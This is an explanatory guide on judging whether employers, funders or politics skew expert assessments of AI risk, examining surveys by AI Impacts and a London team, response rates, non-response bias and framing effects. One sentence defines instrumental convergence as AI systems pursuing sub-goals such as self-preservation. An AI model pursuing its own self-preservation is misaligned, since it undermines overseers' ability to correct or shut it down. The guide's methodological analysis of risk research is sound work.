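# How to Detect Institutional and Political Influence in Expert Assessments of AI Danger

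## What expert assessments of AI danger are, and how outside influence enters them

An expert assessment of AI danger is a judgment, by people with relevant training or experience, of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause serious harm and how bad that harm would be. The harms range from fraud and job losses to existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Legislators and journalists rely on these judgments, but few can examine the technical evidence themselves, so they have to judge the assessors instead. Assessors have employers, funders and political opinions, and are sometimes appointed by officials.

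### The kinds of assessment

The most familiar kind of expert assessment is the one-off survey. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 replies about AI's benefits and harms. Other surveys collect forecasts. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2025) asked 2,778 researchers for dates and probabilities. A Delphi study surveys participants in several rounds and lets them revise their answers after seeing the group's replies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts.

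A repeated panel surveys the same people at intervals. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with top records in past forecasting tournaments), according to its *Introducing LEAP*. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, also from the Institute, reports that the eighth wave repeated a question from the first, about AI's impact on society by 2040.

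Scientific panels review existing research and report on it. In 2025, the United Nations General Assembly decided to create a 40-member panel for AI. In government evaluations, public employees, such as the staff of the UK AI Security Institute, test the models directly. Laboratories also report on their own models. Anthropic, for example, issued risk reports in February and August 2026, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites both.

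These documents differ in how many groups take part in producing them. In a survey, one group writes the questions and another answers them, and outsiders can often reanalyse the data. For a laboratory's report, one company may choose the tests, run them, interpret the results and decide what to publish.

### Drift, calibration and the trouble with extinction

Drift here means a tilt or change in an assessment that comes from who employs, funds, appoints or approves the assessors, or from their shared politics, rather than from evidence. It can raise or lower the assessed danger. An engineer who becomes more or less worried because of test results seen at work has not drifted.

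Calibration is how well stated probabilities match outcomes. When a well-calibrated assessor gives events a 20% chance, about 20% of them happen. A wholly independent assessor may still be badly calibrated, and one under heavy pressure may give a good estimate by luck.

Calibration is easy to measure for rain forecasts, because it should rain on about 20 of every 100 days given a 20% chance. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction happens at most once. They can also be scored only if people survive, so the lowest estimate always scores best, whatever the real risk was.

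Humanity's survival is also weak evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 5% and another puts it at 50%. The first gives survival a 95% chance and the second gives it 50%, so if humanity is still here after ten years, the evidence favours the first by a factor of 0.95/0.50, or 1.9. This is slightly weaker than the evidence from a single toss of heads that a coin is two-headed rather than fair, which has a factor of 2. If the yearly risk is constant, one year of survival gives a factor of only about 1.07. Between experts who say 5% and 0.5%, even the full ten years gives a factor of only about 1.05.

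Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, reaches a similar view by a different argument in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 50%, without claiming that the figure is precise, and expects the basic disputes behind it to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course.

One way around the problem is to ask people what a panel of experts will say at a later date, because those predictions can eventually be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute framed one of its panel's questions this way, and revised its report after readers pointed out an error that arose from the framing. Such questions test predictions of opinion rather than events, so a panel whose members' views all shifted together could score very well without predicting events accurately.

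That leaves indirect checks, on the sample, on the assessors' records with nearer questions, and on the document itself.

### Where influence gets in

Outside influence can affect the choice of assessors, the views they form and express, and the decision about what to publish. Politicisation, which means bending an assessment to suit a policy or a leader, can happen at any of these stages.

Outside influence can enter an assessment through the choice of experts, even when every expert answers honestly. For example, a ministry that needs ten advisers on AI might invite people who have advised it before, having stopped calling the ones who alarmed it over the years. Their average assessment would be more reassuring than that of ten researchers chosen at random.

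A similar effect occurs even when no ministry is involved, because people also select themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard whose median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment fell in the 40–60% band. The median was 5% among AI researchers who answered a nearly identical question in 2023. Self-selection probably explains part of that gap, but the wording and answer format also differed, and more than two years had passed.

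The direction of selection bias in expert surveys is hard to predict. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns that experts who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the concern that surveys over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Both could be true of the same sample, since a person can expect rapid progress and dread it. Sceptics may also refuse to take part. When Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* on when machines would reach human level, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, declined to answer "such a biased questionnaire".

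Outside influence can affect assessments even when the right experts are chosen. Suppose a researcher joins a safety charity where all her colleagues take catastrophe for granted. Three years later, her estimate has risen from 5% to 25%, but she can't name a finding that changed it. Her brother, who works for a software company, privately believes the risk is 25% but tells an interviewer it is "low" because his manager will read the article. Unlike him, she believes the estimate she gives, so the influence on her is harder to detect.

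Companies can put financial pressure on what experts say. Alexander (2026) recounts in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Readers hear from people who refuse such terms but cannot easily tell how many accept them.

Publication is the last stage at which outside influence can enter an assessment. For example, a laboratory might run ten safety tests, one of which goes badly. Its report could be accurate in every sentence and still give that test one line in an appendix, while the other nine get a page each.

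Honest authors face a milder version of this whenever they pick a headline figure. O'Donovan and colleagues report in their abstract that only 3% of researchers prioritise existential risks. Alexander leads with a different survey from the same year, in which over half of 1,580 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad. The figures are compatible because the 3% comes from a question about people's biggest worry, and someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe may still worry more about criminals using AI. But readers who see only one figure will get a very different idea of what the profession thinks depending on which one it is.

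### Why influence does not prove error

A motive alone does not show whether an expert's claim is true. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in a handbook of bad arguments, is named after the mistake of judging whether a claim is true solely from where it came from. A tobacco company, for example, can correctly report the boiling point of water.

Philosophers disagree about how widely the rule applies. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the Blog of the APA, argues that a belief's origins are relevant only when direct evidence does not settle the matter. *The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a chess player who cannot work out a position and trusts a computer's move because of how the computer produces moves. Klement, in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, adds that the best explanation of why people hold a belief can sometimes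 show that the belief is likely to be true. If five hundred engineers think a bridge is unsafe, and the best explanation is that they have seen cracks, their belief is good evidence of cracks. Their belief is weaker evidence if a rival contractor pays all of them, because the payments could also explain it.

Extinction forecasts clearly lack direct evidence, so a forecast's origins matter to anyone who relies on it. If an independent tester would call a model safe 90% of the time when it was safe and 30% of the time when it was dangerous, a verdict of "safe" multiplies the odds of safety by 0.9/0.3, or 3. A tester whose bonus depends on the launch might call a safe model safe 90% of the time and a dangerous one safe 80% of the time, in which case the same verdict multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. That verdict is almost no evidence of safety, but it isn't evidence of danger either. Discovering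 a motive should therefore usually move a reader back towards whatever they believed before the assessment.

Interested parties are sometimes right, too. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual AI progress. The heads of AI companies, who gain from excitement about their products, were only a little too optimistic. Superforecasters, who had much less at stake, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. Todd was also assessing his own earlier predictions, and the forecasts concerned capability rather than danger. Even so, a reader who rejected the company leaders' forecasts because of their motive and relied on the superforecasters' would have had a less accurate view of AI progress.

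### Why a gap between groups does not prove bias

Suppose a survey finds that staff at safety charities put the risk at 30% on average and engineers at chip companies put it at 3%. The 27-point gap combines the difference in what the groups know with the difference in how far outside influence has shifted their estimates. The survey measures only the total gap, so influence could have shifted only the charity staff's estimates, only the engineers', or neither group's if one has simply studied the question more.

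For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people working in AI how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. These differences look like an effect of employment, but the answers also varied with knowledge. Respondents who knew more about "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, were less inclined to call the risks overstated, and 63% of respondents had at most heard of the term.

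Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But the causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary, and the correlation is weak (−0.23, or about 5% of the variation). The safety researchers also knew less than the others about some technical parts of machine learning, so each side can accuse the other of ignorance. The study included only about ten safety researchers, most recruited through the fellowship that funded it. The result gives some evidence that a legitimate explanation is available, but weaker evidence about which explanation is correct.

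Agreement between groups doesn't rule out outside influence either. Alexander argues that experts outside the AI companies are just as concerned as those inside, and that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, when he worked outside the technology industry and the company didn't yet exist. This is good evidence against the theory that company money created the worry. But a community to which both groups belong may still have shaped their views, and a sincere old belief may get more attention now that it is useful.

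### Incentives in both directions

A laboratory has an interest in playing danger down, since frightening test results can delay a launch or invite regulation. It also has an interest in playing danger up. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a technology able to end civilisation sounds well worth buying or investing in, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock market listings. He grants that the risk may still be real. Other critics, to whom Alexander responds, suspect the companies of distracting the public from present harms or seeking rules that only large firms could meet.

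These stories about motive can explain almost anything a company says, which is a reason to distrust them as tests. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Readers could interpret this as employees speaking against their employers' commercial interest or as established firms asking for protection. If the employees had said that all was well, readers could have found a motive for that too.

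Safety charities raise money to prevent a danger, and would raise less if the danger were smaller. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* make a similar objection to AI Impacts, the group behind the survey by Grace and colleagues. They point to its funding links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that counts AI among the main threats to humanity. AI Impacts defends its methods in its *FAQ*. Its academic critics also have interests. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards assessors with political or financial stakes, and conclude that policymakers should attend to social harms and public dialogue, which their own discipline studies.

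Governments can have reasons to favor either reassuring or alarming assessments. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, reports that the Trump administration rejected calls for a slowdown, with the president citing America's lead over China. A government that opposes a slowdown has reason to welcome reassuring assessments. But in the five polls Hendrix collects, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, so a politician could also win votes by stressing the danger. An agency whose budget depends on the threat also has reason to stress it.

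### The order of the checks

Experts nearly always have a possible motive for bias, so it is more useful to look for evidence that it affected the assessment. The questions below start with the sample because a skewed sample makes every later comparison that uses it unreliable. Laboratory reports usually have no respondents, so readers of those can skip to the last three questions.

1. Whom did the organisers ask, who answered, and how did they word the question?
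2. Do employers or funders predict the answers, among people who know about equally much?
3. Do political views, or membership of a particular community, predict them?
4. If the average has moved since last time, did the same people change their minds, or did different people answer?
5. Where the assessors made forecasts that have since come due, how accurate were they?
6. Do the authors give their sources, their uncertainty and their reasoning, as intelligence agencies require of their analysts?
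7. What did reviewers, managers or governments change between the draft and the published text?

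## Check who was asked, who answered and how the question was put

Two of the largest surveys of AI researchers seem to disagree about extinction. In October 2023, the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed researchers in the summer of 2024, and only about 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry.

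### What the two teams asked

AI Impacts asked each participant for a probability, using one of three questions about extinction chosen at random. The table uses the figures in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and "the outcome" means human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
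| Future AI advances causing the outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing the outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The London team asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people replied. The researchers sorted the replies by hand into 51 categories, and a reply that raised several worries could go into up to three. O'Donovan and colleagues put 3.4% of the replies under existential risk, making it the sixteenth most common worry. With so many categories, nearly every worry gets a small percentage, and even the most common, malicious use, reached only 10.6%.

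The same people can answer questions about likelihood and priority differently. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of the sample thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. Voters are not researchers, but if people who think extinction is likely can rank other issues above it, a researcher who puts its probability at 5% can do so more easily.

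The 3% also depends on how the London team defined its categories. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk, although the AI Impacts questions cover both loss of control and disempowerment. Because one reply can be in several categories, the share that mentioned at least one of the three is between 4.0% and 8.4%. That is still a small minority, but it could be more than twice the headline figure. A reply about terrorists using AI to design a plague would probably have been counted under malicious use, and the AI Impacts questions would cover that too if the plague were severe enough.

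Where the questionnaires overlap, the answers are similar. AI Impacts also asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, and the spread of false information ranked first, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Misinformation ranked third among the worries that the London respondents wrote down, and first when they chose from a list. Both groups were also fairly hopeful. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level machines were more likely than bad ones. In the London survey, 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw a balance and 9% saw more risks (Tech Brew, 2025). Beyond the headline figures, both surveys show a profession that expects AI to do good, worries mostly about misuse and lies, and gives catastrophe a small but real chance.

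### What each team holds against the other

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the way AI Impacts framed its survey undermines the findings. They say AI Impacts treated AI researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking them for probabilities reveals little about how uncertain and divided they are. They also point out that the organisation focuses on existential risk.

The complaint about hidden division applies more to newspaper headlines that give only the median than to the survey data. In the AI Impacts results, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and the middle half of the answers to the first extinction question spanned 19 percentage points.

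The complaint that respondents lack privileged knowledge has more force, and AI Impacts accepts much of it. Its researchers write that they know of no unusual forecasting skill among the participants, and that large framing effects count against the accuracy of the answers. They defend the survey more modestly. People had often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and a survey can refute that even if every probability in it is wrong.

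AI Impacts in turn calls the London survey worse in most relevant ways. It objects that the response rate was 4%, that the team reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, that the choice of whom to invite was opaque, and that a fifth of the completed questionnaires were excluded. AI Impacts made these criticisms in October 2025, and the London paper of March 2026 now explains how the team chose whom to invite. The team took 43,325 articles from four AI categories of the preprint server arXiv, identified 165,226 authors and picked 99,516 of them at random. It did exclude 1,058 of 5,318 questionnaires, and the paper says it kept only completed ones from people who had ticked "yes" on the consent form. The criticism about non-response still stands, because O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection but report no test of it.

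The two teams also sampled different populations. AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. The London list included scientists from other fields who apply AI tools, and social scientists who study AI. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. People who publish there plausibly worry more about discrimination and less about extinction, so a headline about what "AI researchers" think depends on who was counted as one.

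### Counting the people who answered

AI Impacts reports a response rate of 15% for its own survey and 4% for the London survey, while the London team reports 7.6% for theirs. All three figures are arithmetically correct, but they were calculated differently. For its own survey, AI Impacts counts everyone who answered any question and divides by the number of working email addresses. The London team counts everyone who started and divides by the total number of invitations. The 4% includes only the questionnaires that the London team used. To make the surveys comparable, the table gives both response rates as a share of all email addresses.

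| | London (2024) | AI Impacts (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses | 99,516 | 20,066 |
| Started | 7,595 (7.6%) | 2,778 (13.8%) |
| Completed | 5,318 (5.3%) | about 2,640 (13.2%) |
| Used in the analysis | 4,260 (4.3%) | varies by question |

Counting only completed questionnaires, AI Impacts had a response rate about two and a half times its rival's, a clear lead but a smaller one than 15% against 4% suggests. The most useful habit for a reader is to find the number of people invited and divide the number of completed questionnaires by it, because organisers tend to choose the definition of response rate that most flatters their own survey and the one that least flatters a rival's.

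Both teams say their response rates are normal for the type of survey. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and surveys sent to more than 20,000 people tended to get about 10%. The London team cites a similar survey of AI scientists that got 8%. These comparisons show that neither team was careless, but not that the people who answered resemble the people who didn't, since every other survey with a low response rate has the same problem.

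### How far non-response could move a result

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not. Suppose a team invites 1,000 researchers, 150 answer, and 60 of those (40%) hold some view. Based on the survey alone, the true share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 6% (60 people), if none of the 850 who did not answer hold the view, to 91% (910 people), if all of them do.

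To estimate how many of the people asked hold a view, a reader has to assume how opinion affects the decision to answer. If people who hold the view are *k* times as likely to respond as people who don't, the true odds are the odds among respondents divided by *k*. Suppose 40% of respondents hold the view, which is odds of 2 to 3. If people who hold it are twice as likely to respond, the true odds are 1 to 3, or 25%. If they are three times as likely, the true odds are 2 to 9, or 18%. If they are only half as likely, the true share is 57%, which is higher than the share among respondents.

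The same calculation shows which published results are fragile. In the AI Impacts survey, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad long-run outcomes from human-level machines. If such people were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, their share of everyone invited would be only half, and any larger difference would put the median for that whole group below 5%. Response rates of 17.4% among the more worried and 12.7% among the less worried would be enough, and a difference of that size is easy to imagine.

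Modest non-response bias could overturn the claim that the median is 5% or more, but the London finding that few researchers rank existential risk first is much more robust. Only 3.4% of respondents ranked it first, so for a majority of those invited to hold that view, researchers with other worries would have to be about 28 times as likely to respond as those who rank it first. A weaker version of the AI Impacts result also withstands more bias. Even if the more worried researchers were twice as likely to respond, about 41% of everyone invited would still see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

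### The tests AI Impacts ran

AI Impacts tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they responded. Its invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. In a pilot, AI Impacts offered $50 to one group and nothing to another. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. Payment also gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part, but the London team did not offer any.

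One reader questioned the sample in a comment under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), saying that researchers unconcerned about AI might not have opened the survey. AI Impacts has several pieces of evidence on this.

The best of these checks uses a question about how much thought respondents had previously given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most, the median probability of extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People who have barely thought about a danger are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire to warn others about it. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest. Even if all of them had given extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and AI Impacts had discarded their answers,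 about 53% of the remaining respondents would still have given such outcomes at least a 5% chance.

About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few quit when they reached the questions about extinction. AI Impacts calculated the worst case, in which the least worried 5% dropped out and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the question. The median answer was still 5%.

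The team also compared the response rates of different groups. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they made up only around a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their underrepresentation lowered the result. In the 2022 survey, the team had tried different logos on the invitation, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning about extinction. Every combination drew a response rate of 8–9%, though AI Impacts admits that this was not a careful experiment.

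All this makes it unlikely that worried enthusiasts produced the 5%. It is weaker evidence about determined sceptics who stayed away, because they would be missing from every subgroup. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, is one known case. He told Scientific American that he read the questions, thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and declined. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it, so his answers are presumably still in the data. Mitchell ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually reply to strangers who email her with extra work, and she suspects that this habit tilts such surveys towards junior people.

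AI Impacts reports that about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. If all of them would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, the share of respondents putting that chance at 5% or above would drop from 57.8% to about 49%, just enough to pull the median under 5%. That is an extreme assumption, since people could see only three pages before they had to answer something, and only the third mentioned extinction. Most of those who left probably did so for ordinary reasons. In 2024 the team gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't responded. Only twelve out of tens of thousands did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

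The charge that AI Impacts shaped its survey to please its funders is harder to test. AI Impacts replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the survey's funding went to the respondents. It also argues that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then feel obliged to create some. This is a fair answer to the suspicion of deliberate rigging, but a weaker one to the milder suspicion that funders and researchers share an outlook that determines which questions seem worth asking, because one would expect easy funding in that case too. AI Impacts' openness is a better defence against this second suspicion. It registered its analysis plan in advance, published the full questionnaire and later released its code, so a hostile reader can look for the bias.

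The 5% median, the figure most people quote, is also three years old and describes opinion in October 2023. The group ran the survey again in 2024, but an FAQ posted on the AI Impacts blog on 31 October 2025 still described the results as "coming soon". Slow publication is common in academic work, so the delay doesn't prove anything about what the results contain. The London answers predate the first reasoning models, as Tech Brew pointed out.

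The 2023 AI Impacts survey and a more recent survey of AI researchers asked different people different questions, so their results do not measure a trend. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey, 35% preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster. That survey asked which rate of global progress over five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. The scale ran from "much slower" to "much faster", with no option to stop. Measuring a change in opinion would require putting the 2023 question to a comparable sample.

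### How wording moves the answer

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than its substance. AI Impacts gave different versions of its survey questions to random groups, so the survey includes several experiments on framing effects.

Two of the three extinction questions got inconsistent answers. Extinction caused by human inability to control AI is a special case of extinction caused by AI, so it can't be more probable. But its median estimate was 10%, against 5% for extinction caused by AI in general, and the 2022 survey produced the same two medians. Perhaps the words "inability to control" brought a particular story to mind and made it easier to believe. A campaigner who picks the "inability to control" wording gets a figure twice as high from the same profession.

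Dietterich made the common criticism that respondents had to assume in some questions that human-level machines will be built. The question about long-run outcomes did include this assumption, which should raise the estimated danger if it has any effect. Yet the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes was 9% on that question, compared with 16.2% on the general extinction question, which had no such assumption. One possible explanation is that respondents to the long-run question had to divide 100% among several outcomes, good and bad, so any probability they gave to catastrophe had to be taken from the other outcomes.

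The effects on dates are larger. AI Impacts asked one group when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked another group the same question about every *occupation*. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the dates should be close. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance for tasks by 2047 and for occupations by 2116, a gap of 69 years. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

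The comparison is imperfect because the two groups' questions differed in other ways. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, and had tried to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. But neither difference obviously justifies a gap of seven decades. A journalist who reports either date alone gives readers a false idea of how settled the forecast is.

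A cleaner comparison kept the definition fixed and changed only the question format. Half of the participants gave the number of years until an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within a set number of years, such as 10 or 20. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away based on answers in the first format and 34 years away based on answers in the second. AI Impacts doesn't know which format is more accurate, so its published estimate of 2047 gives them equal weight.

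The dates depend on the analysts' choices as well as the respondents' answers. Each participant supplied only three points. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's points, then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. The extinction medians need neither step, so they are simpler to check.

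The most extreme framing effect comes from a 2023 study of extinction risk by Karger and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute. Some college graduates were simply asked for their estimates. Others first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the two groups' answers about AI differed by a factor of almost a million. An effect of that size would reduce an estimate of 5%, which would justify emergency legislation, to about 1 in 20 million, which would justify little or no action.

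AI Impacts doubts that its respondents really think the risk is much lower than the 5% it reported. It argues that someone who believed in a one-in-a-million risk and felt obliged to enter a whole percentage would write 0 or 1, but many respondents wrote 10% or more. Those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers. If a little reflection on unlikely events were enough to shrink the estimate, their answers should have been much lower. AI Impacts also knows of only one study that has observed this effect.

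These are good arguments about AI researchers, who are used to numbers. The study also changed both the examples and the format, so it can't show which of them mattered, and an example about lightning may lower people's estimates just as a box marked "%" raises them. It still seriously weakens the evidence from surveys of the public. If a poll reports the public's estimate of extinction risk as a percentage, the figure may mostly reflect the answer box.

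Headlines can hide differences in what surveys asked. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated the chance that AI would drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Comparing these figures with the 5% doesn't show that experts have become twelve times as worried, because a disaster that kills 50 people is far less severe than the end of humanity. The 5% was for "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes outcomes that humanity survives. AI Impacts concedes that many of its respondents may have had something other than literal extinction in mind, so "a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity" overstates what they said.

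If a survey uses only one wording of a question, readers can't tell how much the wording affected the answers. When a team has tried several wordings, the range of results is usually more informative than any single result. A team that publishes embarrassing inconsistencies in its own data also gives some evidence that it isn't hiding others.

### Groups that choose themselves

AI Impacts and the London team at least drew up a list of researchers and wrote to people on it. Many polls have no such list and survey whoever came to an event.

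In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of leaders in the field, polled the people who were due to attend. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%. Asked when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could automate over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, they gave a median answer of 2033. People who work on preventing a catastrophe rarely consider the risk negligible, and the organisers chose whom to invite from among those people, so a high estimate of the risk was almost certain. The organisers warned that the sample probably leaned towards people who consider the risk high.

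The summit poll is useful evidence of what this community believes but poor evidence of what AI researchers believe. The specialists who answered also disagreed about what the question meant. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Two people with the same expectations could therefore have given very different numbers.

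The Harvard audience with a median near 50% had come in March 2026 to hear Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both before and after the talk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, gives the full question. The wording came from AI Impacts, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which excludes futures in which governments step in. Respondents also chose from seven bands instead of filling in a blank. Five of the bands were above 20%, and the lowest was labelled "very unlikely or impossible". An undecided person who picks the middle band would choose 40–60%.

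After the talk, the median rose to the 60–80% band. Of the 15 people who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. A poll that reported only the later answers would have shown a median of about 70%, and readers could not have told how much the talk had raised it.

Another question gives a better idea of how much selection can matter, because several pollsters used the same wording. It asked whether people agreed that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the Harvard audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 national poll and only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Opinion may have shifted between those dates, and the groups differed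 in other ways, since the talk was a public lecture and 64 of the 89 respondents came from outside academia. Even so, the audience had chosen to attend a talk about the end of the world, which probably explains a good deal of the gaps of 23 and about 53 points.

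## Test whether employers and funders predict the answers

Researchers can use survey data to test whether company salaries lower estimates of the danger and charity grants raise them, if the organisers recorded who pays each respondent. The test has three steps.

1. Sort the answers by employer, and separately by funder, and compare the groups.
2. Repeat the comparison among people who share a field, a level of seniority and a country.
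3. If a gap remains, find out whether people's beliefs led them to the job or the job changed their beliefs.

### Comparing like with like

A difference in job mix can look like the effect of a salary. Suppose 200 company researchers and 200 university researchers are asked whether they see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and 28% of the company group say yes, compared with 44% of the university group. The company group has 160 engineers and 40 theorists, while the university group has 80 engineers and 120 theorists. If 20% of engineers and 60% of theorists say yes in both groups, the job mix explains the entire 16-point gap.

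Where researchers studied can mislead in the same way. In AI Impacts' survey, those who had studied in Asia gave higher probabilities of extinction, so staff at a company that recruits heavily there might give higher estimates than staff at its rivals for reasons unrelated to pay.

An analyst can also adjust for too much. If a company persuades its staff that human-level AI is near, comparing only people with the same expectations about human-level AI removes the influence that the test was meant to find. Country of education is usually fixed before someone takes the job, but the job may shape opinions about AI and familiarity with safety arguments. For those, an analyst should publish the gap both with and without the adjustment.

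Recording only a person's main employer, as many surveys do, makes the gap between company staff and academics look smaller than it is, because a professor who consults for an AI company counts as an academic. If 30% of the "academics" take company money and answer as company staff do, a true gap of 10 points between company staff and the other academics is measured as 7.

### Selection into jobs and influence by jobs

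An engineer who expects AI to kill everyone may refuse to work for an AI company, and someone who thinks the danger is invented is unlikely to apply to a safety charity. Both organisations could end up with like-minded staff without changing anyone's mind. But some people join AI companies because they are worried about the technology and want to make it safer.

If selection explains the gap, each person's judgment is as good as it was before they took the job, and a better-balanced sample fixes the problem. But if the job changed people's views through pay or pressure, inviting more of their colleagues makes the problem worse.

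Following people who change jobs is a good way to separate the two. Suppose 50 researchers leave universities for AI companies, and their average estimate of the risk falls from 12% to 8% over two years. Among 50 similar researchers who stay, it falls from 12% to 11%. The first group's estimate would probably have fallen by about one point anyway because of news that reached both groups, so the new job seems to account for about three of the four points.

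That conclusion fails if the people who moved were already becoming less worried and changed jobs for that reason. Estimates from several dates before the move would show whether this happened. People who leave AI companies are another check. Their estimates should rise after they leave if the job had been holding them down. An estimate that rose before the person resigned suggests that they left because they were worried.

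Even if taking a job clearly changes people's views, that would not prove the employer's interests caused the change, because what staff see at work may justify it. An analyst could compare colleagues who have the same access to information but different financial stakes, such as employees with valuable shares and contractors with none. It would also help to check whether newcomers' short-term forecasts become more accurate, as they should if better information changed their minds but not if a financial incentive to reassure people did.

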